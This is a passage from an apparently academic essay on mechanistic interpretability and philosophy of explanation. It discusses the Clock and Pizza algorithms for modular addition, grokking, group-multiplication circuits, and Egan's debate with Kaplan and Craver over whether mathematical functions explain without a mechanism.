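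We can follow every number with a smaller modulus. With $p = 7$ and the single frequency $k = 1$, the numbers 0 to 6 lie in order, evenly spaced around a circle. If $a = 3$ and $b = 5$, their sum is 8, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7.

The embedding gives 3 the coordinates (−0.90, 0.43) and 5 the coordinates (−0.22, −0.97), with the cosine first in each pair. The identities then yield

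$$\cos(w(a+b)) = (-0.90)(-0.22) - (0.43)(-0.97) \approx 0.62$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = (0.43)(-0.22) + (-0.90)(-0.97) \approx 0.78.$$

These are the coordinates of the number 1, or of Tuesday if the numbers stand for days. The logit for each candidate is $0.62\cos(wc) + 0.78\sin(wc)$:

| Candidate $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

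The answer 1 has the highest logit, and the logits decrease with distance from it around the circle. The formula that turns logits into probabilities would give this correct answer a probability of only about 31%. If the network first multiplied all seven logits by 20, the probability would rise to 99.9%.

### Why one frequency is not enough for 113

With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbours lie much closer together. At frequency 1, the correct answer has a cosine of 1, and the answers next to it have a cosine of about 0.998. The correct answer still has the highest logit, but to give it a probability of 99%, the network would have to multiply the cosine by about 3,400. Weight decay penalises such large factors.

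Using a different single frequency only changes which wrong answer comes close. At frequency 14, eight steps come to 112/113 of a turn, so the answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. The network solves this by adding several frequencies that have different near misses. At frequency 35, as Nanda and colleagues point out, the answer that is off by 8 scores −0.990, which cancels its high score at frequency 14. The answer that is off by 16 scores high at both frequencies (0.994 and 0.961), but it scores about −0.65 at frequency 52.

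Their main network used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5, and the highest-scoring wrong answer, which is off by 16, would score about 2.6. Multiplying the scores by 3 would then be enough to give the right answer a probability of 99%.

### Where the products come from

The identities in the second step contain products such as $\cos(w_k a)\cos(w_k b)$. A layer that only takes weighted sums can't multiply one input by another, so the products have to come from another part of the network.

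Attention supplies some of them. At the equals sign, each head divides its attention between $a$ and $b$, with less than half a percent left for the equals sign itself. The share that goes to $a$ is close to

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + h(a) - h(b), \qquad h(n) = \alpha\cos(w_k n) + \beta\sin(w_k n),$$

where the wave $h$ has a single frequency and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that differ from head to head. The head multiplies this share by a vector that contains cosines and sines of $a$, multiplies the remaining share by the corresponding vector for $b$, and adds the two. Because the share itself depends on both numbers, the result includes products of a term in $a$ and a term in $b$. Two of the four heads work in this way, one at frequency 35 and the other at frequency 52. The remaining two have opposite attention patterns that cancel, and their combined effect is to strengthen the waves already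 present in the embedding.

For the other three frequencies the products presumably come from the MLP layer, where the ReLU step can produce something like a product. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, worked this out for a simpler network that has no attention and adds modulo 23. Each of its units receives a sum $\cos(wa + \varphi) + \cos(wb + \varphi)$, where the offset $\varphi$ differs from unit to unit. If the unit squared this sum, the result would be

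$$2\cos^2\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left[1 + \cos(w(a+b) + 2\varphi)\right],$$

which contains the cosine of $a+b$ that the algorithm needs.

ReLU equals half of $x + |x|$, and $|x|$ resembles $x^2$ in that both ignore the sign of $x$. He and colleagues tested whether this resemblance matters by replacing ReLU with other functions after training. The network still got every answer right with $|x|$ or $x^2$, but with $x$ or $x^3$ its accuracy fell to about 4%, which is what guessing among 23 answers would give.

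The formula also contains an unwanted offset and a factor that depends on $a-b$. Each unit's output weights have an offset of $2\varphi$, which compensates for the unwanted one. Some noise terms remain, but they cancel when many units have evenly spread offsets. The factor is more troublesome because, even in the ideal case that He and colleagues analyse, it leaves false peaks at the answers $2a$ and $2b$, each half as high as the true peak when $a$ and $b$ differ.

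He and colleagues also explain why each unit ends up with a single frequency. A unit's random starting weights contain every frequency in small amounts, and all of them grow during training. The frequency that starts largest, with its input and output offsets closest to the required relation, grows fastest and eventually dominates. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism.

### What the researchers measured

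Nanda and colleagues offer four lines of evidence that their transformer uses the rotation algorithm. The most basic is that its numbers are periodic. They decomposed each column of the embedding table into waves across the 113 numbers. There are 56 possible frequencies, since $k$ and $113 - k$ produce the same cosine, and a table of random numbers would contain all of them. The trained table had an appreciable amount of only six, and later parts of the network made significant use of five. The attention patterns and the activations of the MLP units were periodic too. When they decomposed the logits into waves in $a$ and $b$, they found only 20 sizable components, all at the five key frequencies.

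Periodicity alone is weak evidence for a particular algorithm, because many calculations with waves would produce it. The matrix that maps the MLP units to the logits is more informative. It could respond to 113 independent patterns of activity, but it is very close to a rank-10 matrix, so it responds almost entirely to ten. These are a cosine and a sine pattern for each key frequency, and the part of the matrix they leave out is less than 0.55% of its size.

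The researchers then measured how strongly the units' activity matched each of the ten patterns for every pair of inputs. For the cosine pattern at frequency 14, the strength was 44.6 times the product of the two cosines, minus 43.6 times the product of the two sines, plus smaller terms. The identity for $\cos(w_{14}(a+b))$ requires the two coefficients to be equal, and they very nearly are. For each of the ten patterns, a single cosine or sine of $a+b$ accounted for 93% to 98% of the variance in the strength of the match. The formula for the logits, with one fitted weight for each of the five frequencies, accounted for 95% of the variance in about 1.4 million logits, one for every combination of $a$, $b$ and $c$.

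Individual MLP units showed a similar pattern. For 433 of the 512, a formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency, with each term multiplying at most two of them, accounted for over 85% of the variance. The units' output weights matched their frequencies. The 44 units tuned to frequency 14, for example, affect the logits almost entirely through the cosine and sine at that frequency.

None of these analyses intervened on the network while it ran. The fits to activations and logits are correlational because they compare the network's activity with a function of its inputs. The finding about the output matrix differs because it concerns fixed weights, which restrict the patterns that can affect the answer. But a close fit doesn't show that the fitted part of the activity produces the answer. The remaining few percent could matter more than its size suggests.

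### What happened when they changed the network

The fourth line of evidence comes from interventions. Nanda and colleagues replaced parts of the network's activity with the values the algorithm predicts, or deleted those parts, and measured the loss again.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the activity of the 433 units with the fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
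| Keep only the ten patterns in the MLP units' activity | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten patterns and keep everything else | 5.27 |
| Keep only the key-frequency components of the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| In the MLP units, keep only the terms for the cosine and sine of $a+b$ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

For comparison, a network that gave all 113 answers the same probability would have a loss of about 4.7. Deleting any one of the five key frequencies from the logits also raised the loss a good deal, but deleting any other frequency did not raise it.

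Changes to the logits come after the network has finished its calculation, so they test the form of the answer but provide little evidence about how the network reached it. The very high loss of 5.27 was almost guaranteed once the researchers knew that the output matrix ignores nearly everything except the ten patterns. The changes inside the MLP layer are more informative, because the network had to compute its answers from activity that the researchers had rewritten according to the algorithm, and it did about as well as before or better.

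The improvements suggest that the activity outside the formula is mostly leftover noise. They are very small in absolute terms, though, because the loss was already close to zero and a network that is always right can only become more confident. Nanda and colleagues' interventions show that the rotation terms are necessary and nearly sufficient for good performance, but not that the answer can be controlled through them. A more direct test, which they don't report, would be to turn the angle inside the network by one step and check that the answer goes up by one.

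Four more networks with the same design but different random starting weights used the same algorithm, with three or four key frequencies each (2, 9, 19 and 31 in one of them). Removing the key frequencies raised their losses to between 6.5 and 11, and removing all the other frequencies lowered the losses. The researchers also varied the number of layers, the amount of data and the modulus. Every network that they trained with weight decay and that learned to generalize used some version of the algorithm. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same identities in an image generator trained to do the sums with pictures of numbers. Still, researchers have since described other algorithms for the same task.

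### What happens during the long wait

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for it in saved copies of the network from earlier in training, using two measures. The restricted loss is the loss when only the rotation terms at the key frequencies are kept in the logits, so it falls as the rotation algorithm improves. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only the key frequencies are removed. Removing them should hardly affect a network that has merely memorized its answers, so a rising excluded loss means that the network has come to rely on those frequencies.

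The measures divide training into three phases:

- *Memorization*, up to epoch 1,400. The training loss falls, and so does the excluded loss, so the network isn't using the key frequencies yet.
- *Circuit formation*, up to epoch 9,400. The ordinary training and test losses barely move. But the excluded loss rises and the restricted loss begins to fall, which means that the rotation circuit is growing and taking over answers that the network had memorized.
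- *Cleanup*, up to epoch 14,000. The weights shrink sharply, the memorized answers disappear, and the test loss suddenly drops.

So the sudden jump in accuracy comes after several thousand epochs of steady change that can't be seen in the accuracy figures. The mathematical description made that change visible, so it is useful as more than a summary of the finished network. The researchers did need some hindsight, because they took the key frequencies from the end of training. They mention a variant that tries all 56 frequencies and gives similar curves, but they had no way to predict when a network would grok.

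Researchers agree far more about what the trained network does than about why it takes so long to learn it. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, list five proposed explanations for the delay, including the slow formation of good representations, changes in the size of the weights, and competition between circuits. Nanda and colleagues favour an explanation based on weight decay, a steady pressure toward small weights during training. On their account, weight decay eventually removes the memorized answers because they need larger weights than the rotation circuit does.

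*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a testable theory. It defines a circuit as efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. Memorization becomes less efficient with each additional training pair because the network has to store another answer, while the rotation circuit handles new pairs without larger weights. The two should therefore be equally efficient at some critical number of training pairs.

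Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had already grokked would go back to memorizing if training continued on fewer pairs than the critical size. It did, and its accuracy on the other pairs fell almost to zero. They also expected that a network trained near the critical size might end up with a mixture of both circuits. Out of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, at least six settled at a middling accuracy (83% in one case). Few theories of grokking have predicted anything so unexpected, so this is good evidence that efficiency matters when weight decay is present. Varma and colleagues concede that their explanation is incomplete, since other researchers have observed grokking without weight decay.

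Nanda and colleagues found that their networks never grokked without weight decay or some other form of regularization, meaning measures that discourage overfitting. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, trace such failures to rounding. Once a network gets every training pair right, it can keep lowering its loss by scaling up all its logits. The exponential of the correct logit then becomes so much larger than the others that adding them to it doesn't change the computed total. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, for example, adding anything below about 0.0000001 to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. The calculated loss becomes exactly zero, and so does the training signal that would strengthen the correct answer.

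When Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential in the loss calculation with a function that grows more slowly, networks adding modulo 113 grokked without weight decay, even though their weights grew. Shrinking weights are therefore not necessary for grokking. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) nevertheless argues that weight decay acts as a threshold for whether the Fourier structure forms in two-layer networks. Both claims may hold for their own set-ups, because Prieto and colleagues changed the loss calculation.

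He et al. divide the process differently. In their account, the useful frequencies are already growing during memorization, mixed with many others. Weight decay then removes the others while the useful ones keep growing. Later, weight decay becomes the dominant force and slowly perfects the result.

The restricted and excluded losses can't show whether one part of the network memorizes and another part later takes over, because the researchers calculate them from the output alone. Yang (2026), in *Where Grokking Happens*, tested this in slightly larger transformers that added modulo 47. Yang compared the networks just before and just after the change, replacing the activity of their parts with averages in every combination. The embedding, the attention layers and the MLP layers all became more useful for unseen pairs, by similar amounts. The task didn't move from the MLP layers to attention,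 since attention already contributed more to the training answers at the memorization stage. Removing the selected frequencies did much more damage after the change than before it, especially on unseen pairs. Yang concludes that grokking in these networks recodes an existing circuit in terms of waves and doesn't switch from one module to another.

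## How much of the network does the Fourier description capture?

Once researchers had found the rotation algorithm, it was natural to say that mathematics describes the network completely. That statement could mean any of three things:

- *The weight formula.* If one writes out every step from embedding to unembedding and fills in every weight, the resulting formula gives exactly the network's outputs.
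- *The function.* For any inputs $a$ and $b$, the remainder of $a+b$ after division by $p$ predicts the network's answer.
- *The algorithm.* A short procedure, which mathematicians understood before anyone applied it to the network, describes the steps between input and output.

Every network has a weight formula, even an untrained one with random weights. For the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, the formula contains over 200,000 numbers, and someone reading them wouldn't discover that the network adds. The function is far more informative, but it describes a table of 12,769 stored answers just as well as the network.

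So only the claim about the algorithm seriously tests Egan's view, though she does not make this application herself. She holds that a mathematical description explains partly because people already understood the mathematics. If the steps inside the network followed no familiar procedure, her theory proper would have only a list of weights instead of an algorithm. A defender of semantic labels could then argue that the labels explain something the mathematics doesn't.

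### What the rotation account leaves out

The rotation formula leaves about 5% of the variance in the logits unexplained. Removing that remainder slightly improves the network's performance, but anyone predicting the network's confidence on a particular sum would need to know it.

The MLP layer is a bigger gap in the description. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, point out that earlier researchers had described what enters this layer and what leaves it, but not how the layer turns one into the other. Running the layer on every pair of inputs can confirm that the right cosines come out, but Yip and colleagues say this provides "zero understanding" of how the layer works, since it only evaluates the weight formula again. They found a procedure that the layer follows, but in networks that add by a somewhat different method from the one described so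 far.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of small transformer to add modulo 59. One kind had ordinary attention. In the other, they fixed the attention so that it always gave the two numbers equal weight, which meant that it could not multiply them. Both kinds placed the numbers on circles. The networks with ordinary attention then used the rotation algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. The networks with fixed attention used a procedure that they call the Pizza:

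1. The embedding places $a$ and $b$ on a circle, as in the Clock.
2. The network takes the midpoint between the two points, which usually lies inside the circle, like a topping on a pizza. With $w = 2\pi k/p$ as before, the midpoint is

$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

All pairs with the same remainder have their midpoints on one line through the centre.

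3. The MLP layer doubles the angle of the midpoint. Midpoints on the same line can lie on opposite sides of the centre, half a turn apart, and doubling makes this a full turn, so they end up pointing the same way. The layer can do this with absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ has roughly the same shape as $\cos 2t$.
4. The output matrices compare the result with each candidate $c$, which gives the logit

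$$\left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The Clock's logit doesn't have the factor in front. With $p = 7$ and a single circle at frequency 1, four sums have the answer 1 (4 + 4, 0 + 1, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6). The Clock gives the correct answer a logit of 1.00 each time. The Pizza gives it 1.00, 0.90, 0.62 and 0.22, because the midpoint gets closer to the centre as the two numbers get closer to being opposite each other. On a twelve-hour dial, 1 and 7 are exactly opposite, as are 2 and 8, so both midpoints fall on the centre and a network using only this circle couldn't distinguish the two sums. A network can make up for this by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another.

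Zhong and colleagues used these differences to tell the algorithms apart. One test compares how a logit responds to a small change in the embedding of $a$ and to the same change in the embedding of $b$. The Pizza first adds the two embeddings, so the responses should be the same. The Clock multiplies them, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. A second test measures how much the correct logit varies among pairs with the same difference $a-b$, as a fraction of its variation over all pairs. This fraction should be low in the Pizza. Zhong and colleagues also rebuilt the embeddings from only a few circles and ran the altered networks.

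| Test | Fixed attention (Pizza) | Ordinary attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the two responses | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Variation left at a fixed difference | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

When they kept a single circle in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula accounted for over 99% of the variance in its logits, and the Clock formula about 75%. The network's accuracy also dropped to zero at particular values of $a-b$, as the Pizza formula predicts. These results are strong evidence that the two networks work differently, because they come from altering the networks as well as from fitting formulas to their ordinary activity.

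Zhong and colleagues mixed fixed and ordinary attention in different proportions and found a fairly sharp switch from the Pizza to the Clock as the share of ordinary attention increased. Wider networks needed a larger share to switch. Some networks near the boundary may use the Clock for some frequencies and the Pizza for others. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied may also mix the two, since attention supplies products for only two of its five key frequencies.

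Only 34% of the successful one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones, had embeddings that counted as circular. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a looping curve in three dimensions. The criterion was strict, and a network that used waves could still fail it by mixing two frequencies in one direction. But Zhong and colleagues left the detailed analysis of these networks for later work, so their results don't show that every network that adds correctly implements a short algorithm.

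### Addition as an area under a curve

Yip and colleagues studied the Pizza's third step, where the MLP layer doubles the angle. Each unit responds mainly to one frequency and has its own offset $\varphi$. Apart from a scale factor, the unit receives $\cos(w(a+b)/2 + \varphi)$, sets negative values to zero, and contributes to the logit for $c$ in proportion to $\cos(wc + 2\varphi)$. The output offset is exactly or very nearly twice the input offset, as in the network that He and colleagues analysed. The offsets are also spread fairly evenly around the circle.

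Adding up such units is like estimating the area under a curve with rectangles, a method that mathematicians call numerical integration. Each unit supplies one rectangle, with a height equal to the curve's value at the unit's offset and a width that depends on the unit's weights. With infinitely many units, the sum would become an integral that has an exact value:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

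The right-hand side is the cosine the network needs. The factor of 2/3 doesn't change which answer scores highest, because it is the same for every candidate.

A layer with 512 units can only approximate the integral. Yip and colleagues ran one network on all its inputs and found that the sum differed from the integral by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. They also proved upper bounds on this error without trying every input, using only the units' offsets and weights and the fact that the slope of the curve never exceeds 2. These bounds lay between 48% and 70%. A bound below 100% is informative, and the calculation is short, with a number of steps proportional to the number of units plus $p$. The bounds apply to the error in the integral, so they don't guarantee that the network answers correctly.

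The difference between 5% and 70% roughly measures what the explanation is still missing. Some rectangles overlap and others leave gaps, and neighbouring errors partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues found no efficient way to calculate how much. Part of the network's accuracy follows from the explanation, and for now researchers can learn about the rest only by running the network. A figure such as "95% of the variance" can't separate these two parts, because researchers obtain it by running the network on every input.

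The Fourier description also fit other networks reasonably well. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them every unit had matching input and output frequencies. In those 100, the measured errors were below 10% for 82% of the key frequencies.

They also explained why the Clock formula fitted the network's logits better than the Pizza formula, with 98% of the variance explained against 86%, even though the network used the Pizza. Most units also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency. This wave raises the correct logit where the Pizza is weakest, for pairs of numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle, so the combined output looks much like a Clock's. A close fit to the logits is therefore poor evidence about which algorithm produced them. This weakens one of the arguments for the Clock in the original network, though the evidence from inside its layers remains.

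### Two explanations of the same networks

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set with a well-behaved rule for combining any two of its elements. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form another group, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed an algorithm that would work for any finite group.

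Their proposal uses representation theory, a branch of algebra in which "representation" has nothing to do with content. The theory assigns each element $a$ a matrix $\rho(a)$, so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their combination. A network could look up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiply them to get $\rho(ab)$, and score each candidate $c$ by the trace of $\rho(abc^{-1})$, the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace is largest when $c$ is correct. For modular addition, $\rho(a)$ is a rotation through the angle $wa$ and the trace is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, so the Clock is a special case.

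Chughtai and colleagues found that, in a network that combined rearrangements of five objects, traces from two families of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. When they kept only that part of the logits, the loss fell by 70%. Different networks used different families, and the choice looked arbitrary. The researchers concluded that networks share general principles but not particular circuits.

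In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and reached a different conclusion. They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except in a trivial case where each matrix is a single number. On their account, the units sort rearrangements into cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one. Even rearrangements, which take an even number of swaps to produce, form one such block, and odd rearrangements form another. One unit might receive +1 if the left input is even and −1 if it is odd, with the signs reversed for the right input. The total is positive only when the left input is even and the right one is odd, so whenever the unit is active, the combined rearrangement must be odd. Other units carry information about whether a given object ends up in a given position, and 25 such facts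 are enough to identify any rearrangement of five objects.

Stander and colleagues trained 228 networks, and more than 99% of the units took values that clustered on cosets to at least some degree. Many of these units depend on whether the contributions from the left and right inputs cancel out, so reversing the sign of both contributions should do no harm, while reversing only one should greatly reduce accuracy. Accuracy stayed at 100% when they reversed both and fell to 0% when they reversed only one. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value even lowered the loss, which the matrix account doesn't predict. Stander and colleagues also proved that counting shared cosets would produce logits that correlate with the traces, so the fit that Chughtai and colleagues reported is compatible with either explanation.

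*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) tried to turn explanations of such networks, including the coset account, into proofs of the networks' accuracy, much as Yip and colleagues did for the integral. The coset account yielded no useful guarantee, but an account based on what the paper calls $\rho$-sets gave informative guarantees for most of the trained networks. In one example, it guaranteed 100% accuracy where the coset account guaranteed 0%. This shows that sorting into cosets leaves too much of the units' behaviour unspecified, although the units may still respond to cosets.

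### One algorithm or several?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of a single procedure, which is related to the coset circuits. They model this procedure on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. For example, suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits the number to 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second limits it to 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists.

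This method needs a modulus with suitable factors, and a prime has none. McCracken and colleagues therefore introduce approximate cosets. With a modulus of 66, a wave of frequency 11 has exactly the same height at 0, 6, 12 and every other multiple of 6, so a unit that follows the wave responds equally to all these numbers. With a modulus of 67, the heights are only close: 1 at 0, about 0.996 at 6 and about 0.98 at 12. The unit still responds strongly to a set of numbers, but its response gradually weakens from one to the next. Units with other frequencies respond to other sets, and the correct answer is the only number in all of them.

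They prove that if a network's frequencies are chosen at random, the number it needs for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The number of frequencies in trained networks grew the same way. When they replaced units with fitted waves in networks of one to four layers, the networks still got every answer right across a wide range of training settings. In the later layers of transformers, the fits needed waves in $a+b$ as well as separate waves in $a$ and $b$. With a modulus of 66, the networks more often learned frequencies that produce exact cosets.

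This is good evidence that waves are common to many networks that add, but weaker evidence that the networks share an algorithm. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge in their proof that any unit that follows a wave is active on an approximate coset, so part of the unity comes from the definition. They also place the shared procedure at Marr's computational level and allow that the Clock and the Pizza may differ below it. For rearrangements, they rely on the results of Stander and colleagues, and they haven't tested the many groups between the two cases.

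So the number of algorithms depends on how detailed the description is. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They account for this dependence on detail by always defining an interpretation relative to a chosen level of abstraction. They argue that without such a choice, the definition of equivalence gives absurd results.

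They also propose a way to compare two networks without knowing how either one works. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect the task, then check whether a network's internal activity resembles that of its own variants more than that of the other network. If the two networks share an interpretation, each resemblance should be the stronger one in about half of the comparisons, and the score is highest when this happens.

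Sun and Toneva tried this on six hand-written procedures for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count its entries. Networks with the same procedure scored high. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting. Even for procedures the researchers wrote themselves, the scores show degrees of similarity rather than only a match or a mismatch.

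### The same function with different algorithms

A network that uses the Clock algorithm and one that uses the Pizza algorithm can give the same answer to every sum. But we need to know the algorithm, not just the function, to explain why a network limited to one Pizza circle fails when the two numbers lie nearly opposite each other on that circle.

This counts against the view that the function is the whole explanation, but that view is cruder than Egan's. Her theory proper includes the algorithm and the structures it uses, and her example of the calculator and the brain assumes that two adders can use different procedures. She could also describe the difference between these networks in function-theoretic terms, though this application is not hers. Her model of reaching breaks one task into several functions that a mechanism computes in turn. Similarly, the Clock multiplies coordinates,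 while the Pizza averages points and takes absolute values. Mathematicians understood all of these operations long before neural networks existed.

The dependence on detail fits Egan's account less well. If a theorist has to choose a level of abstraction before asking whether two networks share an algorithm, the theorist's interests affect the theory proper as well as the gloss. But once a researcher asks whether a network multiplies or averages, the results of the tests that Zhong and colleagues devised don't depend on anyone's interests.

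When researchers found gaps in the Fourier account, they filled them with more mathematics, such as an integral or a second wave. Stander and colleagues write that they came to "attach semantic meaning" to a pattern in their units, but that meaning was membership in a coset, which is mathematical content in Egan's sense. If some of the non-circular networks turn out to follow no short procedure, her theory proper will describe little of their inner steps beyond the weights, and labeling their inputs "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" wouldn't supply the missing steps.

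## Does the mathematics explain, or the mechanism it describes?

Researchers had to look inside their networks to tell the Clock and Pizza algorithms apart, because a formula that closely fitted the outputs described the wrong algorithm. The new mechanists, a group of philosophers of science, would expect this. Two of them, David Kaplan and Carl Craver, hold that a mathematical model explains a phenomenon only to the extent that it reveals the causal structure of the mechanism behind it. Egan, however, thinks a mathematical function can explain something even when nobody knows the mechanism.

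### What the mechanists require

Kaplan calls his requirement the model-mechanism-mapping constraint, or 3M. As Egan reports it, a model explains to the extent that it meets two conditions:

- The model's variables stand for things that researchers can find in the mechanism, namely its components, what they do and how they are organized.
- Where the model makes one variable depend on another, perhaps through an equation, there is a matching causal relation among the components.

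The constraint is supposed to separate explanations from formulas that only fit the data, and models of how a system works from models of how it might work. Kaplan told Egan that only some of a model's variables need to correspond to components, so a model can partly explain a system.

Kaplan still applies the constraint strictly. For example, he rejects an artificial network, built by David Zipser and Richard Andersen, that combines the direction of the eyes with the position of an image on the retina to locate a target relative to the body. Cells in the parietal cortex seem to do something similar. But Kaplan says researchers can't match the network's inner workings with particular neural parts, and rival models also have some support. In his view, the network shows only how the brain might locate the target.

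### Holding the eyes still

Egan's main counterexample is also about the eyes. People can hold their gaze at an arbitrary position for twenty seconds or more, even in complete darkness, so the brain probably has a short-term memory for eye position. In the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung's model, a network in the brainstem receives a pulse for each eye movement and adds it to a running total, or subtracts it if the eyes moved the other way. If $v$ is the velocity of the eyes and $E$ their position, the network computes an integral:

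$$E(t) = E(0) + \int_0^t v(s)\,ds$$

If the eyes start straight ahead and then move 10 degrees to the right, 4 to the left and 3 to the right, the total is 9 degrees to the right. A second network receives this total and adjusts the eye muscles to hold the position.

Every unit in the first network connects to every other, and any of them can receive a pulse. A pulse pushes the network's activity away from a line of stable states, and the activity then settles at a new point on the line. Each point corresponds to one eye position. But a point is a state of all the units together, and no single unit or smaller group stores the position.

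Egan argues that the model therefore fails Kaplan's first condition, because the values of the integral correspond to states of the whole network, and the network is not one of its own components. The model also fails the second condition, which concerns causal relations among components. A mechanist could stop insisting on components and ask only for activities and organization. Egan thinks this would require only that some neural hardware realize the function, which she already accepts.

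This objection works well against the constraint as Kaplan words it, but less well against the idea behind it. Egan grants that an account of the integrator would be mechanistic "in some intuitive sense", because the integrator's behaviour depends on how its parts interact. That interaction also explains how Seung's network holds a position, since it gives the network's activity stable states to settle into. The integral leaves this out, and would be equally true of a device that stored the total as a row of digits.

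### Description, sketch or explanation?

Mechanists also object that a function without a mechanism merely describes what a system does. Egan answers that a function-theoretic model includes a further hypothesis, that the system produces its behaviour *by* computing the function. Kepler's laws, by contrast, describe the motion of planets that don't compute those laws. She also doubts that there is a sharp difference between models of how a system might work and models of how it does work. On her view, a model moves from the first category to the second as evidence for it accumulates.

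Another objection is that such a model is only a mechanism sketch, an outline with the details missing. Egan doesn't mind the name, but she says the sketch's explanatory force comes from specifying what the mechanism computes, not from the prospect of filling in components later. She compares this to explaining a forest fire by saying that someone started it deliberately, which we can do without knowing the chemistry of the burning materials.

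The comparison doesn't help Egan much. Starting a fire is a cause of the fire, and Kaplan allows that citing an earlier cause can explain why something happened, but a function is not an earlier event. Still, Egan and the mechanists disagree less than they seem to, since she insists that nobody can fully explain cognition without understanding the neural mechanisms. They disagree about whether the function explains anything before anyone understands those mechanisms.

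### The addition network meets much of the demand

Kaplan objected that the parts of Zipser and Andersen's network didn't match the brain's. This objection doesn't arise for the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, because the network is itself the system to be explained (neither Kaplan nor Egan applies their account to this network). The variables in the algorithm that the researchers describe are cosines and sines at five key frequencies, and they located these in the embedding, the MLP units and the output matrix. The algorithm's equations also correspond, at least in large part, to causal relations in the network, since it added as well as before when the researchers overwrote its activity with values from the algorithm.

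So the Fourier account explains the network well by the mechanists' own standard, which is why its success can't show that a function explains without a mechanism.

Before researchers looked inside the network, they knew that it added modulo 113, because they had trained it to. They could therefore predict its answer to any sum, but could hardly explain how it added. In Egan's schema, a system computes $x$ by computing $y$, and in her examples the two differ. If both $x$ and $y$ are modular addition, we learn only that the network adds by adding. The schema becomes informative when $y$ is the multiplication and comparison of cosines, which researchers could identify only after examining the network's parts.

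The mathematics still explains why the procedure gives the right answer for every pair of numbers, which a list of every unit's effects couldn't do. The trigonometric identities prove that any system following the procedure must get the right answer. Interventions then show that this network follows it closely. An explanation of how the network adds needs both the proof and the evidence from interventions.

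### Is a direction a component?

The mechanists' word "component" fits a machine with separate parts better than it fits a neural network. The cosine at frequency 14 is a pattern of activation across many units, most of which also carry the sine. Researchers call such a pattern a direction in the space of activations.

Suppose two units have activations of 3 and 1. Their sum is 4 and their difference is 2, and these two numbers describe the state as completely as the original pair. To raise the sum to 6 without changing the difference, a researcher would set the units to 4 and 2, which changes both units but only one of the new variables. The sum is a direction, and a researcher can manipulate it separately even though no part of the network contains only the sum.

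According to Egan, Craver thinks of components as parts organized in space and time into a whole. She adds that they must be structures of some sort, because the requirement would be trivial if any functionally defined item could meet it. By this standard, the group of 44 units tuned to frequency 14 is a fairly ordinary component, but the cosine pattern within it is not. Unlike an eye position in Seung's network, the pattern is one aspect of the state that can change while the others stay fixed.

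It seems reasonable to count a direction as a component if changing it alone has the predicted effect. Mechanists want components largely to learn what would happen if something were different, and directions can show that too. The drawback is that infinitely many other sets of variables can describe the same activations, and some of them are very contrived.

### Matching interventions

Causal abstraction is a formal theory of when a simple model counts as a description of a complicated system. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to define what it takes to carry out an algorithm. Their example comes from a test that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or neither does.

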